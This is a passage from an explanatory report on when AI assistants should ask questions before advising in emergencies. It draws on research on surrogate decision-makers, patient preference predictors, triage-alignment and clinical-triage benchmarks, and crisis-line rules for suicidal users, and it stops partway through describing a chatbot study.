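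It isn't clear that discussing treatment preferences beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it didn't. In the later review, Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs linked earlier discussions to better predictions, but Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs found that no kind of planning reduced surrogates' errors.

Deciding for someone else can also harm the surrogate. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite a study in which a third of surrogates for intensive-care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. If the agent phones the sister, it should ask what she knows about the mother's wishes, and shouldn't leave her believing the decision is hers alone.

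### Predicting what someone would say

Since a crude rule predicted patients' wishes as well as relatives did, bioethicists proposed a better one, a patient preference predictor that would use survey data and a patient's age, sex and other characteristics. Critics objected that this treats people as members of groups. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model with extra training on one person's emails, health records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. It would predict which treatment the person would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how strong those preferences were.

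A predictor like this could help people who have no surrogate and relieve surrogates of some of their burden. It could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient described a relative's stroke and said they would never want to live like that. Nobody had finished and tested a full version by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

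Several of the objections are about accuracy. The model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data, which would hurt the people with unusual values who most need a personal prediction. Its answer might change with small differences in the prompt's wording. Social media posts often show how people want to appear. Doctors can't confirm a prediction with a patient who never recovers, and a patient who does recover may have changed. Earp and colleagues reply that most of these problems also affect human surrogates, and that researchers should run experiments comparing the model with surrogates. Their reply is fair on accuracy, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say.

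The model may add little if the mother has written clearly about what she wants, because her sister could just read it, or if she has written nothing relevant, because the model would have little to work with. The best argument for using the model is speed, since the evidence may be somewhere in ten years of messages and nobody can read those while a fire approaches. A program that quickly finds the right message and shows it to the family may be more useful than one that produces a percentage.

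The tests so far give accuracies close to those of surrogates:

- *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation. The researchers tried demographic data, information likely to be in health records, and richer personal data. All three models beat the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. Two of the people behind it had been critics of the personalized predictor.
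- Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. With five sample choices from a patient it was right only 53% of the time, and with ten it reached 64%. An earlier abstract, Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes tests of GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients built from real choices about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, caution that results of about 70% concern average choices, and that it's unclear how well models predict individuals who differ from one another.
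- Sim and colleagues had 15 people train an AI proxy and compare its resuscitation decisions with their own in five scenarios. They agreed 86.7% of the time, but participants set out their preferences at the start of each round, so the proxy had fresh information that an agent in an emergency wouldn't have.

Earp and colleagues also cite an accuracy of about 85% for a model that used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values. The original study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, found that the model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves repeated them two weeks later. The model got less than 85% of the answers right, because people don't repeat their own answers perfectly.

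Families may accept predictions as advice without wanting to be bound by them. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy, but many thought surrogates should control how it is used. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, which can't be determined just by predicting what the patient would choose.

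### Setting the values in advance

Researchers studying medical triage have told a model beforehand which values to apply, so that it doesn't have to predict them. Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough help for everyone. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 scenarios around six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness, risk aversion and a tendency to stick to protocol. Each scenario has options that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. For instance, a person with high risk aversion might choose a treatment with a slightly worse expected result because its possible results vary less.

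The researchers described the attribute in the model's instructions, set a target of high or low, and ran the model five times with that target and five times with its opposite. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under the target and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite. With no target, Llama 2 13B picked the matching option about 50% of the time. With a target and voting, it matched 83% of high targets and 86% of low ones. A model that always makes the same choice will match one of two opposite targets and miss the other, so the 50% figure doesn't show that the model was guessing.

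*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with newer models and no voting. Describing the target raised the average match from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. In one case, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Mistral 7B normally treated the thief first, but it chose the other person when the target was to reward good behavior. Results for risk aversion, which matters most to a horse owner in a fire, varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 32B matched 87.5% of the targets, while Llama 3.1 8B did no better with a target than without one. There were only eight risk-aversion scenarios, so these differences are uncertain.

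In a larger test, models followed high targets much better than low ones. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrected errors in the original scenarios and expanded the set to 200. Its method has the model list the relevant features of each option, discard those that don't matter for the target, and score the rest. With GPT-4o, the method raised the overall match from 55% to 79%, but it matched 90.5% of high targets and only 68% of low ones. If the same happened in a fire, an agent would serve a cautious family well but more often ignore the wishes of one that had deliberately chosen to accept risk.

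Kitware, a software company involved in this research, has since replaced high and low targets with numerical ones (Kitware, 2025). The model estimates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the program picks the option closest to the target number. This lets people set intermediate values, but they still have to know what the numbers mean. The mother probably can't say whether her risk aversion is 0.4 or 0.6, though she can say whether she would accept a 1-in-100 danger.

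These studies test whether a model follows values that someone has already set, not whether those values are right for any particular person. In triage, the attributes describe the medic rather than the patients. One of Kitware's attributes is favoring casualties from the decision-maker's own military unit, so a model could match that target perfectly and still treat the wrong person first.

### A fast guess or a slower answer?

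The table compares the main sources. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't form a ranking.

| Source | Evidence on accuracy | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed answer | Average effects of haste are mixed; individual error is unknown | Seconds to minutes, if there is a reply | Depends on wording, fear or a recent conversation |
| Advance instruction | About 30% of patients change their preferences | Immediate, if the agent can find it | Describes a different situation, or is out of date |
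| Surrogate | About 68% for hypothetical treatments | Minutes, if reachable | Misjudges how much a value matters |
| Prediction | About 70% for hypothetical treatments | Seconds, if prepared beforehand | Assumes the person is typical |

Suppose the agent can use a prediction at once or wait two minutes for a rushed answer. The prediction is wrong 30% of the time and the answer 20% of the time, whichever kind of family it is. As before, the family is 70% likely to be horses-first, and the losses are 10 and 40. A perfect answer is worth 7, and each percentage point of error reduces that value by 0.19. The prediction is therefore worth 7 − 5.7 = 1.3, and the rushed answer is worth 7 − 3.8 = 3.2.

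| Strategy | Net value in slow fire (0.5 per minute) | Net value in fast fire (2 per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the prediction | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Wait for the rushed answer | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| Use the prediction, and ask only if it is "load" | +2.6 | +0.9 |

In the fast fire, the agent should use the less accurate source. In the slow fire, it should combine the two. If the prediction is "leave", the agent can give that advice immediately, because a reply with a 20% error rate wouldn't be reliable enough to improve on it. If the prediction is "load", the agent should take two minutes to check, because following a wrong prediction could leave a people-first family 40 worse off. The agent therefore checks 58% of the time and avoids the delay otherwise.

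A predictor with an overall accuracy of 70% can also be useless. If 70% of families like this one are "horses-first", a program that gives all of them that label will be right 70% of the time, but it adds nothing to what the agent already believed. Before using a predictor, designers should find out how often it is wrong about each kind of family and whether it does better than always guessing the most common preference.

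The combined strategy relies on errors in the program's prediction being independent of errors in the mother's answer. If the program learned what she wants from replies she sent in a hurry, it may have learned the errors she is about to repeat, which would make her answer a much weaker check. If she can spend the two minutes getting the children into the truck, waiting does no harm, and the agent should ask about a "load" prediction even in the fast fire.

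## Should an assistant ask before giving emergency medical advice?

An ambulance crew can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, and her family may not answer the phone. Hospitals deal with cases like this every day, so medicine has rules about when a doctor may treat without asking. It also has scripts for asking about a patient's values in the few minutes before a drastic treatment. An AI assistant can borrow from both, although it only gives advice, and the person it advises can usually answer questions.

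### When doctors may treat first

Doctors normally need informed consent, which means agreement from someone who understands the options and their risks. The American Medical Association's *Informed Consent* (2024), part of its code of ethics, allows an exception when the decision is urgent, the patient can't take part in it, and no surrogate is available. The doctor should then inform the patient or surrogate as soon as possible and get consent for any ongoing treatment.

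In an emergency, a patient who is awake and able to decide must still agree to treatment, even if nearly everyone in the same position says yes. The emergency exception to consent is therefore closer to the view that people are owed a say than to the value-of-information formula. It also covers fewer patients than some doctors think. According to *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients*, a systematic review, most people in emergency departments don't need immediate treatment to prevent death or serious harm, and are competent to consent.

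The rules for emergency treatment without consent vary from place to place. In Hawaii, MDedge reports, doctors can use this exception when getting consent isn't reasonably feasible without harming the patient's health, even if the treatment isn't lifesaving. Under Loma Linda University's hospital policy, *Emergency Treatment When Consent Is Unobtainable*, doctors may treat only the emergency itself, and the exception may not apply if the patient has already refused that treatment.

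China's Civil Code has a similar exception but also requires approval from a responsible official at the hospital. According to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, doctors may treat if they can't reach any close relatives, but not if they reach relatives who refuse to give an opinion or can't agree. Trying to ask relatives can therefore change the default from treatment to no treatment without producing an answer.

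Doctors who treat first can often reverse that decision later. They can take a patient off a ventilator once they learn that the patient wouldn't have wanted it, but they can't take back a drug that has caused bleeding in the brain.

### A few minutes before the ventilator

Intubation means putting a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can breathe for the patient. It can save someone with treatable pneumonia, but it can also prolong the death of someone who hoped to die at home. Many seriously ill older people care more about quality of life than about living as long as possible, according to *Index to Predict In-hospital Mortality in Older Adults after Non-traumatic Emergency Department*. The same paper cites a review in which 56% to 99% of older emergency patients had no advance directive available when they arrived.

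*Rapid Code Status Conversation Guide* (Ouchi and George, 2020) gives doctors a script for this situation. The doctor first checks that there is no advance directive, then asks the family what they have heard, breaks the bad news and asks what the patient could do before the illness. The doctor then asks whichever questions about values fit, such as how much the patient would go through for a chance of more time, which abilities make life worth living, and whether any condition would be worse than dying. Finally, the doctor repeats back what the family said to confirm it, and recommends treatment aimed at either comfort or recovery.

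The family describes the values, and the doctor uses them and medical knowledge to make one recommendation, which the family can accept or reject. They never have to choose from a list of procedures. An assistant could divide the work the same way.

Patients' answers to questions about their goals often change what doctors do. *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* followed 153 emergency patients who died or went to a hospice within two days, or who needed intensive care. Sixty had a conversation about their goals, and 46 of those conversations led to a change, such as a new decision about resuscitation or a different care plan. The rate would probably be lower if doctors had this conversation with all such patients, because they may have started conversations mainly where they expected them to matter.

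*‘It's not magic’*, a study of older patients entering hospital, found that discussions of resuscitation lasted 1 minute 45 seconds on average. Eleven patients wanted resuscitation, 20 didn't, and 12 were uncertain or unclear. A doctor who guesses will often be wrong when patients are this divided, but more than a quarter gave no clear answer even when asked. *Nurses’ Perceptions of Facilitating Advance Care Planning Conversations in the Emergency Department* describes a fuller interview about future care that takes six minutes.

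### Two decisions about a stroke

Stroke is a good test of whether to ask, because researchers have estimated both what people would choose and how much each minute matters. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 pairs in a Michigan emergency department. Each pair was a patient who wasn't having a stroke and a surrogate, a relative or friend who might have to decide for them. The patient and surrogate separately heard four imagined stroke scenarios. The patients chose for themselves, and the researchers checked whether the surrogates made the same choices.

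Every scenario offered tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The alternatives were no treatment, a procedure to remove the clot, and two trials of an experimental treatment. The standard trial gave patients an equal chance of receiving each treatment, while the adaptive trial assigned more patients to whichever treatment was doing better.

| Alternative to tPA | Patients who chose tPA | Patients who chose the alternative | Surrogates who matched the patient |
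|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 97.5% | 2.5% | 96% |
| Clot removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 87% |
| Standard trial | 78.5% | 21.5% | 74% |
| Adaptive trial | 42% | 58% | 49% |

In all four scenarios, someone who always guessed the more popular choice would have matched more patients than the surrogates did.

The calculation also needs an estimate of the harm from waiting. *Stroke Thrombolysis*, which modeled outcomes for 2,258 patients in Australia and Finland, estimates that each minute saved before treatment with a clot-dissolving drug adds an average of 1.8 days of healthy life, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7. If a question about stroke treatment takes 1.75 minutes, as long as the average resuscitation talk, patients lose an average of 1.75 × 1.8 = 3.15 days of healthy life.

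Suppose doctors give tPA unless a patient asks for something else. If they instead asked all 200 patients whether they want the drug, the 195 who do would lose 195 × 3.15 = 614 days of healthy life to the delay, and the other five would be spared an unwanted treatment. To justify the delay, unwanted treatment would have to be as bad for each of those five as losing 614 ÷ 5 = 123 days of healthy life.

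In the adaptive trial, everyone has to wait because the trial determines which treatment they get. The wait totals 630 days, but the question now matters to the 116 patients who would rather join. For the wait to be worthwhile, missing the trial only has to be as bad for each of them as losing 5.4 days.

| | tPA or no treatment | tPA or adaptive trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose answer would change the treatment | 5 of 200 | 116 of 200 |
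| Break-even loss per patient, 1 min 45 s question | 123 days | 5.4 days |
| Break-even loss per patient, six-minute question | 421 days | 19 days |

Asking about tPA can still make sense even if the higher figures are right. Someone who fears surviving with a severe disability more than dying might well accept losing four months of healthy life to avoid unwanted treatment. Patients also need a brain scan before tPA, so asking on the way to the scanner may not delay treatment. The consent rules require doctors to ask anyway if the patient can answer.

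The drug's benefit also shrinks relative to its risk as time passes. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes pooled trials in which the drug raised the odds of a good outcome by about 75% when given within three hours of the stroke, but by only about 26% between three and four and a half hours. The added risk of fatal bleeding stayed about the same. A patient who would readily accept the drug at one hour could reasonably hesitate at four, so the question becomes more useful later, when there is less time to ask it.

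More than a third of stroke patients can't consent because the stroke has affected their thinking or language. Surrogates' answers about joining an adaptive trial didn't predict what patients wanted, since 57% of patients wanted to join when their surrogates said yes and 59% did when their surrogates said no. Five surrogates refused the clot-dissolving drug tPA, but four of those five patients wanted it. The numbers are tiny, but in this sample, giving everyone tPA would have gone against five patients' wishes, and following the surrogates would have gone against eight.

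Doctors can't enroll people in research without asking just because their answers would have little value. The AMA sets stricter conditions for emergency research than for treatment. For example, there must be too little time to get a surrogate's consent, and researchers must later ask whether the person wants to continue.

The participants were younger (46 on average) and more educated than most stroke patients, and most were white. All the choices were hypothetical, and nobody could answer "undecided". Bryant and colleagues suspect that the adaptive trial confused people, which could explain why surrogates predicted choices about it so badly. The answers also reflect what people knew in 2011. Few wanted clot removal, but a later analysis, reported by NeurologyLive, found that every minute saved before treatment added 4.2 days of healthy life for patients eligible for it. People who turned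 it down in the interview may have been judging the evidence rather than expressing a value.

### What a chatbot has to decide

A chatbot mainly decides how urgently to send someone for care, since it can't give treatments such as the stroke drug tPA itself. Calling an ambulance keeps most options open because the patient can still refuse tPA at the hospital. Before that point, a user's values rarely change the advice, but facts such as whether a headache came on suddenly often do.

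*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models notice when they don't have enough facts. Its 500 cases, built from medical conversations and similar sources, reveal each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the model should ask for missing information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit or recommend urgent care. Eleven models answered 269 held-out stages in their own words, and GPT-5.5 classified what each reply told the patient to do.

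In 74 of those stages, the right step was to ask for more information. Given only the patient's words, the models asked 19.0% of the time. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit too soon. The models were much better at spotting explicit danger, and with the instruction they correctly recommended urgent care 75.8% of the time.

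The exact percentages are uncertain. Two human reviewers checked 120 of GPT-5.5's classifications, and one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%. A length limit may also have cut off questions at the end of long replies, though a question that comes only after 200 words isn't much use to a sick person.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 135 of the same stages to test Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible action instead of writing a reply. When Jev had to choose among the four actions, it chose to ask in only 3 of the 37 stages that called for asking. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. The researchers then gave Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information to recommend care. It correctly identified 36 of the 37 stages where it needed more information, but it also wrongly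 identified 54 of the other 98 as needing more.

With a stricter threshold for asking, Jev caught 26 cases and raised 15 false alarms. The loose threshold catches ten more cases but adds 39 needless questions, which is worthwhile only if missing a needed question is about four times as bad as asking a needless one. That may well be true for someone with vague stomach pain, because the advice could still go either way. For someone with a drooping face, the advice is already "call an ambulance", so the assistant should use the strict threshold. The researchers tried the separate question only with Jev, and rewording it changed 15 to 17 of the 135 decisions, so designers would have to test their own version.

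### When a conditional answer counts

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, has grading criteria that more readily allow advice before a question. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. For conversations about emergency referrals, they distinguished three situations. In a clear emergency, the reply should tell the user to get immediate care. If there is no emergency, it should suggest a suitable next step. In a conditional emergency, where a missing fact determines whether the user needs immediate care, it should explain when such care is necessary and either describe the likely scenarios or ask for the missing fact. A separate group of conversations tests context-seeking, where a good reply asks for the details that would most improve the advice.

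You and colleagues also had five models sort 453 of the emergency conversations into the three categories.

| Model | Emergencies recognized | Conditional cases recognized | Conditional cases treated as emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| Jev | 95.7% | 85.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 78.9% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.4% | 70.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.1% | 61.7% | 35.0% |

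These scores look far better than the ones for noticing missing facts, but the models only had to name the category, not write a reply that asked for anything. They aren't HealthBench's official scores, which grade full replies, and they don't cover the context-seeking group. The two benchmarks also have different standards for what an assistant should do. In HealthBench, "If you also have chest pain, call an ambulance" can be a complete answer to a conditional case, whereas in CARE-Bench the assistant should ask about the chest pain before recommending care.

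These tests all cover factual questions. In CARE-Bench, the right action depends on the patient's symptoms and history, so two patients who report the same things need the same advice, whatever their values. A model could get a perfect score without ever asking about values. The tests do show that models often give advice before they know enough, even when the missing information is an ordinary medical fact that any nurse would ask about. They are probably no better at noticing when they don't know how a patient feels about dying in a hospital.

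*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 cases with four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. In 170 of them, the agreed label covered two neighboring levels because either was medically defensible. Asking about the patient's values might be useful in cases like these. If a patient could reasonably go to the emergency department tonight or see a doctor tomorrow, the choice may depend on how much they dread a night in the waiting room compared with a small risk of getting worse at home.

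### A defensible order

The assistant should address immediate safety first. If a woman writes that her husband's face is drooping and he can't speak, the reply should start with "Call 911 now." His values or medical history would change that advice only in a few cases, such as hospice care.

If the danger isn't clear, the assistant should next ask the question most likely to change the urgency. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models four opening messages, such as one from someone who was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. An instruction to first ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency reduced this to zero.

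But the person who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal. In further runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when a model asked. Before the script disclosed the skipped dose, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. That difference isn't meaningful with so few runs, but the models clearly tended to ask questions before advising without asking about the diabetes. Designers could prepare a first question for each common complaint, as the evacuation agent could before fire season, so that an assistant asks "Do you have diabetes or any other long-term illness?" whenever someone reports vomiting.

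Asking more questions doesn't necessarily make an assistant safer. In *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated online consultations, models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. These models also gave longer replies, which left more room for error, so the questions themselves may not have caused the increase.

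Questions about values come third, and only when the options involve a real trade-off. This can be the choice between going to the emergency department tonight and seeing a doctor tomorrow. The assistant could ask, "Either is reasonable. Going tonight is a little safer but probably means hours of waiting. Which matters more to you, the extra safety or avoiding the wait?" If the patient is already on the way to the hospital, questions about ventilators or clinical trials should usually wait for the doctors, who will know the diagnosis and can explain the odds.

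### Do people need one clear instruction?

A frightened person with no medical training may not want a series of questions. The opening example in the CARE-Bench paper supports this concern. A user who wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" got advice to sit down, a long list of warning signs, a list of possible causes and finally four questions. A dizzy person could easily stop reading before the questions.

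Stronger evidence shows that people struggle to use models' medical knowledge. In a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public, led by Bean and cited by Hua and colleagues, models working alone identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In AcuityBench, all 12 models understated the urgency more often in conversation than when they had to pick a level from a list. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 26% of the time in conversation and 7% when picking from a list. So even a model that can identify the right level of care often doesn't communicate it.

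A firm recommendation may also help people with training. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers simulated trauma cases with a time limit. The providers were more likely to decide correctly with an AI summary and a recommendation than with no AI support, while the summary alone made no significant difference. But the summary with a recommendation was not significantly better than the summary alone, and the participants were all clinicians, so the results may not apply to frightened relatives.

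The objection is a good reason to limit each message to one clear instruction, such as "Call 911 now" or "Tell me whether the pain is in your chest," but it doesn't show that the assistant should never ask. An assistant that lacks a key fact can give a clear instruction that sends someone with a dangerous condition to bed. The objection also applies to value questions, which should lead to a recommendation, as they do in Ouchi and George's script, rather than leave the user with a list of considerations.

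The hardest case for a single instruction is a patient dying at home. Suppose a daughter types that her mother, who has terminal cancer, is struggling to breathe. For most people, "Call 911 now" is right. But if the mother is in hospice care and has refused intubation, an ambulance crew could give her the treatment she was trying to avoid. The assistant can handle this by adding one exception that the daughter can check at once: "Call 911 now. If your mother is in hospice care, call the hospice nurse instead." It doesn't need to ask how the mother ranks comfort against survival, because she has already expressed much of that preference by enrolling in hospice.

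If an ambulance is coming, the assistant has time to ask questions that would have taken too long a minute earlier. It should first help the daughter with anything her mother needs, then ask whether her mother has refused any treatments and where the paperwork is, so the daughter can have it ready for the crew. If there is no paperwork, the assistant can write down what the daughter remembers her mother saying, in two sentences she can read aloud when the crew arrives.

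## What should an assistant ask someone in a suicidal crisis?

Asking someone who is thinking about suicide a question can itself help, because it lets them talk about something they may have told nobody. In a fire or a stroke, asking takes time and only the answer is useful. A suicidal person's answer can also go out of date faster. Suppose a student writes to an assistant at one in the morning that she doesn't want to be alive anymore. If the assistant could send a police officer to her door, how she ranks safety against privacy would matter, but she may rank them differently a few hours later.

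### Asking directly

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 crisis centers that people can reach by phone, text or online chat. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation. The supplemental guide to the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* sets two questions, which counselors may put in their own words:

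- whether the person has thought about suicide today or in the last few days
- whether they have already done something today to hurt themselves

Both questions are factual, and counselors should ask them within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. The second can't wait because a yes may mean the person needs an ambulance before anything else. The first deliberately covers several days because someone who isn't ready to talk about tonight may be able to talk about last week. The 988 Lifeline expects this to build enough trust for a fuller answer.

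Researchers have looked for evidence that asking about suicide puts the idea in someone's head, as many people fear, and have not found it. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and pooled the results of eight that compared people who were asked with people who weren't. Asking made no significant difference to suicidal thoughts or behavior, self-injury or distress, though the reviewers want more high-quality trials before anyone rules out harm completely. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) combined 18 studies and found a small drop in suicidal thoughts, of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Some of that drop may have happened without the questions, because the analysis included comparisons of the same people before and after they were asked. The questions in this research came from surveys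 and interviewers, so the findings support questions from a chatbot only by analogy.

### How long does a crisis last?

*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, by Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, followed 105 adults who had thought about suicide in the past week. For 42 days, participants used their phones to rate how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to, sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Across 20,255 responses, periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Current intent predicted later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

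Delay can be less dangerous in a suicidal crisis than in a fire, where each minute of conversation adds to the danger. If the person hasn't acted on their suicidal thoughts, an hour of conversation may help them through the worst of those thoughts, so talking can serve as an interim measure. Talking isn't enough if they have already harmed themselves, which is why counselors ask about that so early. Intent can also rise within a few hours, according to *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, so an assistant that was told at nine o'clock that the person was safe should ask again at midnight.

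### Sending help without consent

The 988 Lifeline tells counselors to use the least invasive intervention that can keep someone safe. They should first work with the person on a plan that reflects the person's wishes, such as having a friend stay the night, a visit from a mobile mental-health team, or a ride to the hospital. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, but counselors must do it if an attempt is already in progress, or if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon and, despite the counselor's efforts, can't or won't do anything to stay safe. A supervisor later reviews each dispatch and considers whether a less invasive approach would have worked.

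Doctors can use the emergency exception to consent only when a patient can't take part in the decision, but crisis counselors can override the refusal of someone who is awake and messaging them.

Emergency dispatch is rare among all callers but common among those in the most danger. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports that emergency services went out on about 2% of the calls that the main group of reporting centers answered between late 2019 and 2023. Among calls that counselors judged to involve imminent risk, 25.3% led to a dispatch with consent and 24.8% to one without. In another 8.4%, responders couldn't find the person. A caller in serious danger therefore has about a one-in-four chance of a dispatch without their consent, though Drapeau cautions that centers record these cases differently. The 988 Lifeline tells the public that callers consent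 to over half of dispatches. Across all the centers in Drapeau's data, callers consented to 53% of dispatches with a recorded consent status but 46% of all dispatches, because nobody recorded consent when responders couldn't find the person.

988 Lifeline (2024) gives three reasons for overriding a refusal. People are usually ambivalent about dying until the very end, and calling a suicide prevention service suggests that part of them wants to live. Severe distress can stop them from seeing other ways to reduce their pain, an effect psychologists call cognitive constriction. Psychosis, drugs or alcohol may impair their judgment further. If a crisis distorts what people want, their refusal is poor evidence of what they would choose the next day, and someone who dies during a two-hour peak cannot reconsider.

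Coppersmith and colleagues' results support this argument for intent, but less so for desire. For 46 of the 105 participants, the most common rating of desire was above zero, so a wish to die was part of how they normally felt. People can also predict their own future state with some accuracy. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?* (Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2024), 94 adults predicted each night how strong their desire would be the next day, on a scale from 0 to 10. They were exactly right on 35% of days, too high on 37% and too low on 27%, and most errors were small. But they made these predictions at a set time each evening, so the results may not hold at the worst point of a crisis.

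Unwanted intervention can also cause serious harm, and 988 Lifeline itself lists many of the risks. Police carry weapons, and their encounters with people in distress have ended in injury and death. A visit can reveal a teenager's sexuality to their parents or make a violent partner more dangerous. Ambulance and hospital bills can add to the money problems that contributed to the crisis. The trauma and shame can also deter people from seeking help again. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent. 988 Lifeline revised its rules in 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new rules were functionally "not that different" from the old ones.

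Deterrence is hard to see in a single case. Suppose that 100 dispatches without consent save two lives, but 1,000 other people hear about them and decide not to contact a crisis line. If contact would have saved one in 500 of those people, the policy loses as many lives as it saves, and a supervisor reviewing the 100 cases would never hear about the deaths. These numbers are invented, and 988 Lifeline gives no estimate of the real ones. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% worried that they would be forced to go to a hospital. The poll did not measure how many people decided against calling.

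The evidence on how quickly suicidal intent passes supports keeping someone safe for the next few hours more than it supports taking away control of their care for longer. It also gives an AI agent that can make phone calls a reason to be cautious. 988 Lifeline prefers that its trained counselors get a supervisor's approval before they request a dispatch. An agent has more reason to involve a human counselor before it calls the police against someone's wishes, unless an attempt is in progress and there is no time.

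### Questions for tonight and questions for later

The assistant should not ask the student, "Does your safety matter more to you than your privacy?" If she is about to attempt suicide, it should urge her to get emergency help whatever she answers, and asking suggests that her survival is negotiable. If she isn't, such an abstract question invites her to work out her deepest priorities when she is least able to.

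Someone in a suicidal crisis can still have a say in how they get help. An assistant can ask, "Do you want to talk, or would you like help working out who to contact?" The answer is a small preference that the person can easily change, and it determines what the assistant does next.

| Question | Kind | When |
|---|---|---|
| Have you done anything to hurt yourself today? | Factual | First |
| Are you thinking about suicide? | Factual | First |
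| Who could be with you tonight? | Factual | Once it is clear that she doesn't need an ambulance |
| Would you rather talk or get help contacting someone? | Preference about support | At the same point |
| May I message your sister? | Permission request | Before contacting the sister |
| In another crisis, who should know, and who shouldn't? | Value question | When she is calmer |
| Which treatments would you accept or refuse? | Value question | When she is calmer, ideally with a clinician |

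The last two answers could go into a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone states their treatment preferences before a crisis. Such a directive is a kind of advance instruction, and reviewers using 988 Lifeline's form check whether the counselor looked for one.

To make a safety plan, a counselor and the person in crisis write down warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and steps to make the person's surroundings safer. They begin the plan during the crisis conversation, but it also prepares the person for a future crisis. An assistant can help by asking for one item at a time, so that the person chooses each step.

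The evidence that safety plans work is mixed. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found five studies of plans used on their own, and the plans didn't reduce suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. All five studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (House, 2022) called an earlier, more positive meta-analysis "too sanguine". Plans appear to work better when someone follows up with a phone call or an appointment, according to *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*. A chatbot that helps someone write a plan but never mentions it again would leave out the follow-up, which has better evidence behind it.

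### What chatbots do

These conversations are common. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites that estimate alongside a figure of 800 million weekly users, which together would be about 1.2 million people a week.

In the most detailed recent test, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The scripted user then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

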